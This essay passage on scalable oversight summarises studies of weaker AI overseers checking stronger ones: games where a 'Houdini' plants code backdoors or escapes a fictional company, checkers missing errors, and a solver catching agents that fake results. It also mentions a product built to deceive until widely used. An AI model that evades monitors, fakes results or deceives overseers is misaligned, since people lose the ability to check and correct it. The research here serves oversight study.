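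New machines and policies have similar problems. A national policy may not allow a fair comparison, because it applies to everyone in the country, and people also change their behaviour in response. Yudkowsky's third step is most convincing for products like these, whose effects depend on bodies and societies that nobody fully understands.

### Measuring how oversight weakens

If people can't check a superintelligence's work themselves, they might ask a trusted but less capable AI to do it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well this works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to catch or resist the other, the "Houdini". They used the results to give each model an Elo rating in each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, roughly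 measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. In chess, a player 400 points behind would score about 9%.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
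| Mafia | Find the one player out of six who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The estimates allow for several steps of oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger again, and so on. Every step has to work, so the overall chance of success is

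*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that step *i* succeeds. Three steps that each work 80% of the time give only 51%. On the other hand, smaller steps are easier, so there is a best number of steps for each game. The table assumes that people choose it.

These figures are rough. In the code game, even the strongest Houdinis fooled the weakest Guards only about half the time, so an estimate of 10% must depend heavily on extending the trends to stronger models. More capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. The models were also playing assigned roles in games much simpler than real oversight. The more useful finding may be that the balance between deceiver and overseer differs between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

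A checker can also do badly when nobody is trying to fool it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's answers. On math problems, one large model rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. On the hardest problems, using a more capable checker barely helped.

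Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which partly makes up for this. If the weak model got 50 of 100 problems wrong, the checker would miss 16 of its mistakes. If the strong one got only 10 wrong, the checker would miss about 8. People would receive fewer wrong answers from the strong model, but the check would do very little to protect them.

People can improve such checks by leaving the logic to a program. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract simple facts from an AI agent's actions and turn the user's request into formal rules. A solver then checks whether the facts obey the rules. In one example, the user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March for a flight that lands on 16 March. The solver will catch this mismatch, which an AI judge might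 overlook.

Ordinary AI judges were 78–85% accurate at detecting whether small agents had faked their results, but only 62–71% accurate with agents about ten times as large. With the solver, accuracy stayed at 91–96%. It was lower on two other sets of tasks, at about 64–84% with a leading model as the judge. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of three leading AI models, including that judge, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the agent's actions or misreading the user's request, which is much like asking for the wrong theorem.

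Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which models seemed better at producing answers than at judging them.

### Danger without mystery

A product that people understand can also be dangerous. On 6 August 1945 an atomic bomb destroyed much of Hiroshima. The physicist Yoshio Nishina, who had led one of Japan's atomic bomb projects, went to the city two days later and soon confirmed what the weapon was. His understanding of the physics did not protect the city. A superintelligence could likewise defeat people with a weapon that their experts could explain a week later.

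Some outputs are dangerous because people can follow them, such as clear instructions for making a poison. Others do harm that nobody intended. In 1928 chemists developed CFCs as safer fluids for refrigerators. They understood how the fluids carried heat, but the warning that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer came in 1974, from Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. A lack of understanding can also be harmless. Nobody yet knows how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that has not put anyone in danger.

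But damage is harder to predict and repair when people don't understand the product that causes it. Once chemists knew how CFCs destroyed ozone, they could look for less harmful substitutes. If people depended on a superintelligence's product that they didn't understand, they might notice that something was wrong but have to ask the superintelligence to fix it. They would then have to trust its explanation, which might be unfaithful, and its repair, which might be as hard to check as the original product.

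### What recipients can do

People could refuse a product they can't follow, but they would lose whatever good it might have done, such as curing a disease. Refusal also protects them only if others refuse too. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines that DeepMind refuses to run a dangerous system and Facebook's AI researchers destroy the world two years later.

They could instead wait until somebody understood the product. If doctors had done this with aspirin, patients would have gone without it for about seventy years. If the product worked because of a brute fact, the wait would never end. Waiting can also give a less careful rival time to catch up, so it may work only if competitors agree to slow down together. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, on the Foretellix CTO Blog, discusses one such effort, a letter and later proposal to slow development of the most advanced models while making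 them safer. The post suggests a cycle of going back after an incident, fixing the problem and checking again.

Testing a product is usually faster than waiting for an explanation of it. People could begin with a few volunteers or one isolated machine, and expand only if nothing went wrong. The volunteers would bear the first risks, and slow or rare harms could still go unnoticed. A product designed to deceive might also behave well until it was in wide use. And some products, such as a permanent change to the atmosphere, cannot be tested on a small scale.

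Trusted checkers would avoid some of these risks, since they can examine a product before anyone uses it. Proof checkers take little compute and are very reliable, but somebody has to write down exactly what "safe" means. AI reviewers can handle vaguer questions, but they may miss the same problems as the maker. OpenAI's code reviewer, for instance, uses the same underlying model that writes the code. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee.

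People could also ask for something less powerful that they could check, such as a simpler machine or a program with a proof that it never does certain things. They would probably lose some performance, as OpenAI did when it trained a model to write easy-to-check solutions. Yudkowsky would say that anything people could check completely would be too weak to protect the world. His critics reply that many modest products, such as better safety tests and monitoring systems, might protect it together. That depends on whether people had time to build and check them before somebody used a more dangerous product.
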